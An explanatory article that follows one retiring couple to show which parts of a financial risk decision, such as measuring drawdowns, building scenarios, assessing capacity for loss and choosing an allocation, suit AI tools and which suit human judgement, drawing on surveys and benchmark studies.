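# Dividing financial risk decisions between AI tools and human judgement

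## The parts of a financial risk decision

A financial risk decision is a choice about how much possible loss to accept for a possible gain. Households make these decisions when they split savings between shares and bonds, financial advisers when they recommend funds to clients, and banks when they decide how much to lend and to whom. Until recently, people did the work themselves with the help of spreadsheets and statistical models. General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now do much of it. They can look up prices, calculate past losses, write out scenarios and suggest a portfolio if asked. How much of this work to hand over depends on which part of the decision it involves.

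### One household and its question

For example, a couple aged 60 who retire next year might have 1,000,000 dollars, 70% of it in shares and 30% in bonds, and need 36,000 dollars a year from it for essentials. They have to decide how much to hold in shares at retirement. This decision is about their allocation, the split of a portfolio between equities (shares in companies), bonds, cash and other assets. Holding more shares gives the money a better chance of outlasting them and keeping up with prices, but it also exposes them more to a crash in the first few years, when they are drawing on their savings and no longer earn wages.

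Their decision has nine parts.

| Part | In the couple's case |
|---|---|
| The question | How much to hold in shares at retirement, for what purpose and over how many years |
| The data | What they own, owe, spend and expect to receive, plus the price history of their shares and bonds |
| Past losses | How far a portfolio like theirs fell in earlier crashes, and for how long |
| Peer comparison | What similar households hold at the same age |
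| Scenarios | What becomes of the 1,000,000 dollars if shares halve in the first year, or if inflation stays high for a decade |
| Capacity for loss | How much they could lose before the 36,000 dollars a year is in danger |
| The choice | An actual figure for shares: 70%, 50%, 35% |
| Override | Whether to depart from the figure a model recommends, say because of an illness the model has no entry for |
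| Review | A later check on the data, the calculations and the reasons for the choice |

A mistake near the top of the table affects everything below it. Suppose the couple tell a tool only that they are 60 and have a million dollars. The tool could measure past losses flawlessly and still give an answer that suits a different couple with a good pension and no need to touch the money.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how much the question matters. They asked 1,000 US adults to write the message they would send to an AI model for spending and investing advice, gave the messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated the working lives and retirements of people who followed the replies. Messages from men, from people with high financial literacy and from people who had used such models before each led to about 5% more wealth at retirement than messages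 from women, people with lower financial literacy and people who had not used the models. By adding random gender labels to messages that gave no gender, the researchers found that about two-thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended shareholdings came from men and women asking different things, and one-third from the model giving different advice on the same question. When the researchers wrote messages that included all of a person's circumstances, the advice came closer to what economic theory prescribes for saving and spending over a lifetime. These results come from simulations, and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, though they still cannot use facts that nobody supplies.

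### Willing to lose and able to lose

Volatility and maximum drawdown both measure past risk. Volatility is how widely returns scatter around their average, and analysts usually express it as the standard deviation of yearly returns. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak to a later low in a series of values. A surprisingly good month raises volatility as much as an equally surprising bad one, and the order of the months makes no difference. Order does affect drawdown. Six bad months in a row cause a large drawdown, while the same six scattered among good months may cause only a small one. The couple will be selling about 3,000 dollars' worth of investments a month to live on, so a large drawdown early in retirement would force them to sell when prices are low.

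To decide how much risk to take, the couple need to know their risk capacity and risk tolerance as well as these two measures. Risk capacity is how much a person can lose and still meet their obligations and cover essential spending. Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to take, regardless of how much they can afford to lose.

The couple's willingness to take risk can be high when their capacity for it is low, or the reverse. Suppose they sat calmly through every crash of the past thirty years and would happily put the whole million into shares. If shares halved just after they retired, they would have 500,000 dollars, and spending 36,000 a year would use that up in about fourteen years, when they are 75. (This sum ignores dividends, any recovery and inflation, which a proper calculation of capacity must include.) Their willingness would then exceed their capacity. If they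 instead had a pension that covered all their essentials, they could lose half the million and still pay every bill. But their willingness would fall short of their capacity if a 10% fall would keep them awake and have them selling by the end of the week.

Financial regulation combines the two in suitability, the legal requirement that advice fit the client's circumstances, aims and ability to bear losses. This duty falls on advisers and their firms, not on general-purpose chatbots. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of today's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set out the test in *Assessing suitability* (2011). An adviser needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation meets the client's objectives, and that the client can financially bear the risks and has the experience and knowledge to understand them.

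Human advisers do not always match investments to a client's attitude to risk or check the client's capacity for loss. Of 366 client files that failed the suitability test between 2008 and 2010, the FSA attributed 199 to investments that did not match the client's attitude to risk. It also found that most advisers considered how much risk a client wanted, but many took too little account of how much the client could lose. The sample leaned towards riskier firms, so the figures do not represent the whole market.

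### What makes it high-stakes

In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) call a decision high-stakes when it could bring a large loss and would cost a great deal to reverse. Whether a loss is large depends on the person's means. A loss of 100,000 dollars would take away nearly three years of the couple's essential spending, but a family with fifty million dollars might not notice it.

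The consequences of their allocation may be hard to reverse, even though they can sell shares on any working day. Selling after a crash locks in the loss, and at 68 they are unlikely to get back the jobs they left at 61.

They will also rarely repeat the decision. Most people retire only once, whereas someone who buys into a fund every month has hundreds of chances to notice a bad habit. Kunreuther and colleagues observe that people get little practice at such choices, and that the feedback is sparse and easy to misread. In an earthquake simulation they describe, participants saw little damage because protection worked, concluded that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and spent too little on protection. A couple who held 90% in shares through a calm decade could similarly conclude that they had been prudent when they had been lucky.

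Two more of their findings apply to a retirement portfolio. People who face a hard choice with no obvious right answer tend to leave things as they are. For this couple, that means keeping 70% in shares, a split set during their working years. The wording of a risk also changes how seriously people take it. Managers pay more attention to a one-in-five chance of an earthquake over the 25-year life of a factory than to a one-in-a-hundred chance each year, though the two risks are nearly the same. If asked, an AI tool can restate a yearly risk over a whole retirement in seconds.

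### Chatbots, agents, risk models and robo-advisers

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text, that can answer questions, write code and use other software. It generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a plausible continuation of the text so far. Without other tools or data sources, it has only its training and what the user types. If a user asks for the worst fall of a 70/30 portfolio since 1990, it will produce a figure based on its training. That figure may be right, or it may be a hallucination, an answer that sounds plausible but is false or invented.

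Search lets the model fetch the actual price history and link to it. Code execution lets it calculate the fall from those prices, and anyone can rerun the calculation. The result can still be wrong, but a person can find errors such as the use of the wrong index or a series that leaves out dividends. Below, an AI tool means an LLM together with whatever data, search and code execution it has.

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, classifies uses of AI by the role left to the person. At one end, the person is an operator, who might ask the tool to explain a bond fund. A collaborator works through the options with the tool, and a consultant supplies preferences while the AI leads and recommends. An approver signs off trades that the AI has prepared. At the other end, an observer sets limits in advance and watches the results. People can already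 take this last role by using agents, which are AI tools that plan and carry out several steps themselves, sometimes including transactions. Mills notes that the US investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents and have them trade on set criteria. A chatbot's wrong number has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an agent may trade on a wrong number without waiting for anyone.

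Banks and investment firms have long used risk models, which are quantitative methods that turn data and assumptions into estimates of possible losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, defines a model in *Model Risk Management* (2026) as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce estimates. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not count, so working out how far the couple's portfolio fell in 2008 does not take a model, but simulating ten thousand possible retirements does. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving.

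A conventional risk model has explicit inputs, so an analyst can change one assumption, run it again and see how the result changes. An LLM may answer similar questions differently when the wording or context shifts, which Mills counts among the obstacles to its use in regulated work. An LLM can also write a conventional model, such as a retirement simulation, and run it. The estimate then comes from the code, and the analyst needs to check the assumptions the LLM put into it, such as an average return of 7% that the user didn't specify.

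The robo-adviser is the older form of automated advice for households. In its questionnaire form, it asks every customer the same questions, scores the answers and matches the score to one of a handful of ready-made portfolios. The same answers give the same portfolio, so the service is easy to test, but the questions or the scoring can still be wrong. The FSA examined 11 risk-profiling tools, most of which used questionnaires and scores like these, and found that nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results in some circumstances. An LLM can take in details that a form has no box for, such as a loan to a daughter or a house the customer plans to sell. But it has no fixed list of questions and may never ask about a pension. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner interviewed in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026), complains that "it's not asking you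 all the questions."

### How far people already delegate

The most detailed survey evidence comes from Britain, where the research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 adults with a bank account in April 2026 for the Mills review. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that about 26% considered tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Mills summarises the first figure as trust in these tools "for financial advice", which slightly overstates it because the question also covered information. Some of the 26% may trust a chatbot to explain what a bond is but not to give advice.

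Respondents were less willing to use an AI the more freely it could act. Of those surveyed, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviews their finances and makes recommendations, 30% would use one that acts with their permission each time, and 20% would use one that acts alone within goals they have set. For saving and investing, the figures were 34%, 28% and 20%. The FCA equates one in five to 11 million adults. But only 4% of respondents said they would definitely use the autonomous version, and 68% said they definitely or probably would not.

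Actual use is more modest, with 16% of people who manage any personal finances using AI to help. They mostly use it to summarise or explain things, though 61% also ask it what they should do. Yonder/FCA asked people who had used AI while shopping for financial products what they did next. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% followed the AI's suggestion.

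Surveys elsewhere show a similar gap between consulting an AI and acting on its advice. In the United States, Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* reports that 25% of 1,000 adults had used AI for their finances by March 2026, and 5% had made a specific investment because of what they learned. The French markets regulator, the AMF, found in autumn 2025 that 59% of people with investments never use AI to guide or change them, 33% do so occasionally and 8% do so frequently.

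Samples of active investors give higher numbers. Euronews (2025) cites a survey by the trading platform eToro of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, which found that nearly one in five use AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covers 666 people aged 18 to 40 who, as of July 2026, were investing or thinking of it. Four in five had used AI for help with investing, and 38% thought it was fine to make decisions based on the AI's output alone.

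People of the couple's age are less willing to hand anything over to AI. In the British survey, 14% of those aged 55 to 64 would use an AI that acts alone within set goals. In the United States, Gallup polled 5,075 adults in spring 2026. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. For Generation X, which includes 60-year-olds, Morga puts the figure at 16%, compared with 34% who had gone to a professional adviser.

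## Deciding which tasks to hand to an AI tool

People can use an AI tool for only part of a financial decision. The couple could have a tool calculate how far their portfolio fell in 2008 and still decide for themselves how much to hold in shares. For each task, they need to know whether they can easily check the result, whether the tool has the facts it needs, and whether the question is about facts or about their values. They also need to know how much an error would cost, whether they could undo it, and whether anyone else would be held responsible for it.

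### Five tests for a task

A result is easy to check when checking it takes much less work than producing it. If a tool reports that a fund's maximum drawdown was 51% and gives the dates of the peak and the low, the couple can look up two prices and do one division. They can then glance at the price chart to see whether a deeper fall happened at some other time. But if the tool forecasts that shares will return 5% a year for the next thirty years, they can't check that until they are about 90.

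In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) sort work by what it costs to automate and what it costs to verify. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". The thirty-year forecast belongs there, since a tool can write one in seconds but checking it is too expensive. They also warn against relying on one AI to check another, because both may miss the same errors, so the couple would learn very little from a second chatbot agreeing with the forecast.

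The tool also needs the relevant facts. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. In one experiment, they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions, mainly because it often failed to work out the missing context. To work out a drawdown, a tool with search can find everything it needs, because fund prices are public. To assess the couple's capacity for loss, it would need to know about their debts, pensions and health, and whether they mean to help a daughter buy a house. Supplying all this would reduce their privacy, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes is a problem with any task that needs a lot of context.

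Some questions have no right answer for a tool to find because they depend on what the couple want, such as whether they would rather leave more to their children or worry less about money. Others are factual, such as how far the portfolio fell in 2008. Many questions mix fact and value. To answer "Is 50% in shares too much?", the couple need to know how likely the money is to run out before they are 95 if they hold 50%, and to decide how much of that risk they will accept. They can separate out the first question, which is factual, and give it to the tool.

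The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which the user can delete, with executing a financial trade, which they class as irreversible. The couple could buy back shares they had sold by mistake, but they would pay that day's price and might owe tax on the sale. Mills expects financial firms to make the same distinction, automating routine, easily reversed tasks more and putting stronger controls on actions that involve large sums or matter a great deal to the customer.

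The last test is whether anyone else is accountable for the result. If a regulated adviser recommends an unsuitable portfolio, the client can complain and may get compensation. Mills warns that users of general-purpose chatbots have no such formal route, and that few of them know it. If the couple follow a chatbot's advice and it turns out badly, they bear the whole loss. An adviser who uses an AI tool for the calculations remains responsible for the advice.

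Unclear liability can limit delegation even when the tool works well. In *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing on the Mills review, the law firm Freshfields says that a regulated firm is likely to insist that a person confirm each step of a transaction if it can't establish who is responsible for losses caused by another company's agent.

### An expected-cost rule

The couple can combine several of these tests in one calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues published a simple version for professional work. A professional has a model do the task, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is then:

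> model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × cost by hand

Here w is the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred the model's work to a human professional's. On average, a review cost 86 dollars and doing the task by hand cost 361 dollars, while running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. The method saves money only if w is above about 24% (86 divided by 361). With GPT-5, w was 39% and the average cost fell to about 307 dollars. With the older GPT-4o, w was 12.5% and the average cost rose to about 402 dollars, because the professional paid for a review and then usually had to do the work anyway. Both models are now out of date, but the same calculation works for any model.

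This formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. When other experts rated a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they judged about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every result that isn't good enough. In a retirement decision, the errors that nobody catches do the most damage, so the rule needs a term for them. Hand the task over if:

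> checking cost + (chance of error × chance it is missed × loss) < cost of doing it by hand

When an AI tool's work is quick to check, people are usually less likely to miss an error. The tool is more likely to make an error when it lacks relevant facts, and the loss from an error is larger when the step can't be undone.

Two examples show how far apart the answers can be. All the figures in them are illustrative.

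Suppose the couple's adviser wants the maximum drawdown of 40 funds. Calculating it by hand would cost 300 dollars in staff time. An AI tool can do it for almost nothing, and checking a sample of the results costs 30 dollars. The tool has a 5% chance of making an error that matters, and the check has a 10% chance of missing it. If the error gets through, the couple buy the wrong fund and lose 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 50 dollars, which brings the total expected cost to 80 dollars. Since this is well below 300 dollars, the adviser should give the task to the tool.

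Now suppose the couple ask a chatbot how much they can afford to lose, and give it only their ages, savings and yearly spending. The chance of a serious error might be 30%, because they left out a loan they have guaranteed. The chance of missing the error might be 80%, because they have no other figure to compare it with. If a missed error would lead them to take too much risk and lose $100,000, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $24,000, not counting the cost of any checks.

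A financial planner might do the same work for 2,000 dollars. A fair comparison also has to count the planner's mistakes. If the planner had a 5% chance of making an undetected error of the same size, that would add 5,000 dollars in expected losses, for a total of 7,000 dollars, still much less than the total cost of using the chatbot.

Combining the two may be cheaper than using either alone. Suppose the couple give the tool a full list of debts, pensions and commitments, which cuts its chance of error to 10%. They also pay a planner 500 dollars to check the result, which cuts the chance of missing an error to 30%. The expected cost is 500 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 100,000, or 3,500 dollars. But for some tasks a thorough check costs nearly as much as the work itself. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of monitoring an AI on high-consequence tasks can make a human the cheaper choice.

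The inputs are guesses, so it helps to work out how wrong they could be before the answer changes. Rough guesses are good enough in both the fund and chatbot examples. In the fund example, the chance of an undetected error is 0.5%, and doing the work by hand would be cheaper only if that chance rose above 2.7%. In the chatbot example, the chance is 24% and would have to fall below 7% for the chatbot to be a better choice than the planner.

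An adviser who does the same task for many clients can replace the guesses with records. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, recommends recording error rates, review time, and how often reviewers accept a wrong result. A household has no such records, but it can calculate three of the 40 drawdowns itself and compare the results with the tool's.

The rule works with averages, which suit an adviser who checks hundreds of fund tables a year, but the couple will retire only once. If an error could leave them unable to pay for food and heating, small savings on other tasks won't make up for it, so they should look at the worst outcome as well as the average. The rule also doesn't help with questions of value, where there is no error to estimate, or with who is responsible for the result. They need to settle both before doing any arithmetic.

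### How much control to keep

Once the couple decide to use a tool for a task, they still have to decide how much it may do without them. The five human roles in the Mills review, from operator to observer, come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Such scales are older than LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

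Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what a model can do. Developers can require a model to ask its user before every step, even if it could manage a portfolio alone. The couple's decision fits on the scale as follows.

- As operators, the couple plan the work and the tool helps when asked. Feng and colleagues recommend this role for high-stakes work that takes expertise, where a mistake would be expensive or it would be unclear who was accountable. The couple should be operators when they frame the question, choose the allocation and decide whether to override a model.
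- As collaborators, they share the planning and the work with the tool and can take over any part of it. This suits gathering the data, building scenarios, working out capacity for loss and reviewing the result, because each of these mixes calculation with facts or judgements that only the couple can supply.
- As consultants, they leave the lead to the tool, which suits peer comparison. The tool can search for surveys of what households hold, and the couple tell it which households resemble theirs.
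- As approvers, they can have the tool measure past losses and sign off the result, because a short check is enough to catch most errors.
- As observers, they would leave the tool to act alone, and no part of the allocation decision belongs here. Afterwards, though, they could have a tool check their portfolio every month and alert them if shares drift more than five percentage points from the target, since an alert moves no money.

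Approval gives less protection than it seems to. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that disengaged users may end up rubber-stamping whatever the agent proposes. Mills adds that human review weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. If the couple approve a trade every month without reading it, they have become observers, even if the tool still requires their approval. They are then more likely to miss an error, which can make delegation the wrong choice under the expected-cost rule.

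### The case for delegating more

One long-standing argument is that people keep too many tasks for themselves. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from the same information. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into an equation or a fixed rule and takes the result. By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared the two. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl concluded from these studies that the mechanical method is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

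*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with mechanical predictions, such as those from an equation. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers analysed the data, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Even then, the equation is the better choice because it costs less than an expert and always gives the same answer from the same facts.

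If this held for the couple's decision, they should distrust a planner's instinct, and their own, wherever a formula exists. But a chatbot's opinion is not a mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense. Unlike an LLM's answers, the equations in these studies were fixed, and researchers had compared the equations' predictions with real outcomes. The evidence therefore supports a tested retirement simulation written by an LLM more than the LLM's own view of how much to hold in shares.

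The studies also concern predictions that people make many times and can score. After enough patients, researchers can tell whether the doctor or the equation was right more often about who would recover. Some financial decisions are similar. A bank makes thousands of loans and finds out within a few years which borrowers repaid, so it has good reason to rely on a statistical model, except in rare cases where a lender knows something important that the model leaves out. The couple's allocation, however, is a single choice whose result will take decades to appear, and it depends partly on what they want as well as on predictions.

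This reply doesn't show that human judgement is better where scores are missing. People also learn badly from rare decisions with little feedback, as Kunreuther and colleagues found. The couple are well placed to answer questions of value, because the preferences are theirs, but there is much less reason to think they can guess returns well. For questions about returns, they would do better to test a range of assumptions than to trust any single forecast, whether from a person or a tool.

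In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap exists partly because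 developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in mathematics and coding.

None of these tests involved household finance, and the gap may not last. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people who emphasise the gap confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. If that is right, the chance of error in the expected-cost rule will soon fall for many tasks, and the couple should then delegate more of them. But they would still struggle to recognise the remaining errors in a thirty-year plan and have to decide how much risk they wanted to take.

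### Who does what

Applying the tests to the couple's case gives the following division of work. "Both" means the tool searches and calculates while a person supplies facts or makes the judgements.

| Task | Who | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Person | It depends on what the couple want the money for | Each partner writes down an answer separately, and they compare |
| The data | Both | Prices are public, but only the couple know what they owe and spend | Compare the entries with account statements and a second source of prices |
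| Past losses | Tool | Each drawdown has one right answer, and an error is cheap to find | Look up the peak and the low for a sample of funds |
| Peer comparison | Both | The tool can find surveys, but the couple know which households resemble theirs | Open the survey and confirm the age group, the date and the figure |
| Scenarios | Both | The tool can calculate hundreds, but nobody can verify which will happen | Recalculate one by hand, then change one assumption and see whether the result moves as it should |
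| Capacity for loss | Both | The arithmetic is easy, but one missing debt could lead to a ruinous mistake | Have a planner go through the inputs against a year of bank statements |
| The choice | Person | It weighs growth against security, and the couple bear the loss | State the largest acceptable loss in dollars and compare it with their capacity |
| Override | Person | It rests on something the model leaves out, and someone must answer for it | Write down the reason before acting |
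| Review | Both | The tool can repeat the calculations, but people must judge whether the reasons still hold | Ask someone who had no part in the choice to read the record |

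## Measuring past losses

The couple can have an AI tool measure past losses, but a drawdown has a single correct value only after someone decides which data to use and how to treat dividends, inflation and fees. Analysts who make different choices can correctly report that US shares fell 51% or 57% in the financial crisis.

### Calculating maximum drawdown

The formula for maximum drawdown compares the value on each date with the highest value so far:

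> maximum drawdown = the largest value of (Pₜ − Vₜ) ÷ Pₜ over all dates t

Here Vₜ is the value on date t, and Pₜ is the highest value up to and including that date. A computer has to go through the series only once. It keeps two numbers, the highest value so far and the largest fall so far, and updates both at each date. In the programming language Python, this takes five lines:

```
peak = values[0]
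worst = 0
for v in values:
    peak = max(peak, v)
    worst = max(worst, (peak - v) / peak)
```

Suppose a fund is worth 100, 120, 90, 110, 66 and 130 at the end of six successive years.

| Year | Value | Highest so far | Fall from the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 25% |
| 4 | 110 | 120 | 8% |
| 5 | 66 | 120 | 45% |
| 6 | 130 | 130 | 0% |

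The maximum drawdown is 45%, the fall from 120 to 66. To get back to 120, the fund has to gain 82%, because the gain starts from a smaller base. Recovering from a fall of d requires a gain of d ÷ (1 − d), so a 20% fall requires a 25% gain and a 50% fall requires a 100% gain.

Two mistakes are common. One is to measure from the starting value, which gives 34% (from 100 to 66) and misses the part of the fall that wiped out earlier gains. The other is to take the highest and lowest values in the whole series without checking which came first. That gives 49% (from 130 to 66), but the 130 came after the 66, so nobody suffered that loss. Code makes the same mistake if it reads a price file from the top and the newest date is listed first. Both figures look plausible, so the couple wouldn't notice the error at a glance.

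### Recovery time, value at risk and expected shortfall

Maximum drawdown measures only the largest fall in value. It doesn't show how long that fall lasted or whether other falls were nearly as large, so the couple should ask for the five largest drawdowns with their dates.

Time to recovery is how long the series takes to return to its earlier peak. In the example it is four years, from year 2 to year 6. Some analysts count from the low instead, which would make it one year. Lopez de Prado and Peijan (2004) use the phrase "time under the water" for a related measure. Time to recovery leaves out the depth of the fall. It also leaves out withdrawals, so a couple who sell investments every month will take longer to get back to their earlier peak.

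Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a stated small probability of exceeding over a stated period. Suppose the five worst losses in 100 months of data were 8%, 9%, 10%, 12% and 21%. The one-month VaR at the 95% level is about 8%, because the portfolio did better than that in 95 months. VaR does not measure how bad the other five months were.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst cases, here 12%. It is the same whatever order the losses came in, but the order affects the maximum drawdown. If the five bad months came in a row, the portfolio would fall by 48%. If good months separated them, the maximum drawdown might be only 21%. Lopez de Prado and Peijan point out that VaR refers to a fixed period, whereas drawdown covers the whole time someone is invested. Banks that can exit a position in days have good reason to use VaR, but the couple will be invested for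 decades.

### Choices to settle before asking

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed at 1,565.15 on 9 October 2007 and at 676.53 on 9 March 2009, a fall of 57%. Other reasonable methods give smaller figures for the same crash.

| S&P 500, 2007 to 2009 | Daily closes | Month-end closes |
|---|---|---|
| Price only | 57% | 53% |
| Dividends reinvested | 55% | 51% |

A price index leaves out dividends, which reduce an investor's losses and shorten the recovery. The price index took until March 2013 to regain its 2007 peak, but an investor who reinvested dividends recovered during 2012. Month-end data miss any low in the middle of a month, so they never show a larger maximum drawdown than daily data for the same dates. The couple will sell investments once a month, so month-end values with dividends reinvested describe their position quite well.

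Inflation made little difference to losses in 2007 to 2009, but a large one in the 1970s. The S&P 500 fell 48% between January 1973 and October 1974, from 120.24 to 62.28. Consumer prices rose by about 20% over the same period, so the fall in purchasing power was about 57%, as bad as in the financial crisis. Inflation can matter even more for bonds. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculate in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that a dollar invested in US bonds in 1900 had grown to $284 by the end of 2025, but to only $7.50 in 1900 dollars. The couple's essentials will cost more as prices rise, so they should ask for losses in real terms (after inflation).

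Currency affects the risk of owning foreign funds. Dimson and colleagues find that shares in 20 foreign countries since 1900 had an average volatility of 23.4% a year in local currency and 29.2% in dollars. For bonds, the figures are 14.9% and 20.6%. These figures don't measure drawdowns, but more volatile returns usually bring deeper falls.

The choice of period can matter more than all the other choices. From 2010 to 2019, the S&P 500's largest fall was about 20%. If the couple asked only about that decade, they would get an accurate figure but miss the crash just before it.

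Fees make a smaller difference. A charge of 1% a year would have deepened the 55% fall by about 0.6 percentage points, though it also slows every recovery. A mixed portfolio also requires a decision about rebalancing, which means trading to restore the original split. If shares fell steadily by 51% over 16 months and bonds stayed flat, a 70/30 portfolio would lose about 36% without rebalancing. With monthly rebalancing it would lose about 39%, because its owners would keep buying shares as prices fell.

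The couple can put all of this in one request. They might ask for the five largest drawdowns since 1926 of a portfolio with 70% in a named share index and 30% in a named bond index, rebalanced every January, with income reinvested. They would ask for these to be calculated from month-end values in US dollars, after inflation and fees of 0.2% a year. They should also ask for the date and value of each peak and low, and the date of each recovery.

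### From memory, from a web page or from code

An AI tool can answer this request in three ways, and the couple should find out which one it used.

An AI model working from memory will probably give the right figure for a famous crash, because thousands of articles repeat it, but it may invent one for a small bond fund. In both cases, the reader can't check the figure from the answer alone.

If the tool retrieves a web page, the couple can open it and see the number. But whoever calculated that number made all the choices above, often without listing them. Two pages that give 51% and 57% for the S&P 500 can both be right because they reflect different choices, and a tool that quotes one of them may not mention the difference.

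Whenever the number matters, the couple should ask the tool to run code on a price series, because they can then check both the code and the data. The remaining danger is mostly in the data. The file may have missing months, run from newest to oldest, or lack the adjustment for a share split. When a company replaces each share with two, the price halves but shareholders lose nothing, and code run on unadjusted prices will report a 50% crash.

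### How often models get the calculation right

In *BacktestBench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on backtests, which apply a trading rule to past prices to see how it would have performed. They built 18,246 questions from more than six million daily price records, covering 5,401 companies on China's three main stock exchanges from January 2020 to September 2025. More than half of the questions ask for a number, such as the return, maximum drawdown, volatility or Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility). The rest ask which of several stocks, settings or strategies did best.

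Each question describes a rule in words, such as buying when yesterday's trading volume was above its 12-day average. The model has to work out which indicators the rule needs, write a database query to fetch the prices, then write and run Python code. A number counts as correct only if it is within 0.001 of the reference answer, so if the reference drawdown is 45%, the model's answer must be between 44.9% and 45.1%.

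| Model | Calculating a number | Picking the best stock |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen3 Max | 44% | 86% |
| Seed 1.8 | 43% | 86% |
| GLM 4.7 | 39% | 80% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 31% | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 39% |

The models picked the right stock much more often than they calculated the right number, partly because wrong numbers can still put the stocks in the right order, and partly because a guess from a short list will sometimes be right.

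Models did better on maximum drawdown than on most other measures. GLM 4.7 got 55% of the drawdown questions right but only 22% of the volatility questions. Seed 1.8 got 53% on drawdown. GPT OSS 120B scored 17% on volatility and 13% on the Sharpe ratio. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on both volatility and the Sharpe ratio, but every model was weak on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that drawdown is easier because the code only has to track a peak and the fall from it, while volatility and the Sharpe ratio require calculating variances and converting daily figures to yearly ones.

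In some cases, Gemini 3 Pro fetched the right data and identified the right indicators but still got the wrong answer because of errors in its code. In a volatility case, the code left out the starting capital and so omitted the first day's return. It also used the wrong formula for one indicator, which changed the purchase dates, and bought shares on the last day, which the rules forbade. In a Sharpe ratio case, the code also omitted the first day's return and made a similar forbidden trade. None of these errors stops a program from running. Similarly, Kimi Linear 48B wrote database queries that ran 99% of the time, but it got only 0.2% of the numbers right.

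The couple's task is much easier than these because they have no trading rule to interpret. Most of the errors in the volatility case couldn't occur, and the 55% understates how well a model would do with a plain list of prices. The missing first day could still affect their result. If a portfolio goes from 100 to 90 to 80, its drawdown is 20%, but code that drops the first value gives 11%.

An earlier test did use supplied data, and its results were the opposite. In *When LLM Meets Time Series*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight models write and run code on financial series, and accepted any answer within 0.05 of the right one. Most of the models got yearly volatility right 82% to 100% of the time. On maximum drawdown, seven models were right 9% to 45% of the time and the eighth never was. These rates are rough, because they move in steps of nine percentage points, which suggests about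 eleven questions for each measure. Ye and colleagues attribute the differences to how simple and familiar each formula is. Sign conventions could also explain some failures, since code that reports a drawdown as −45% would be marked wrong if the correct answer was recorded as 45%.

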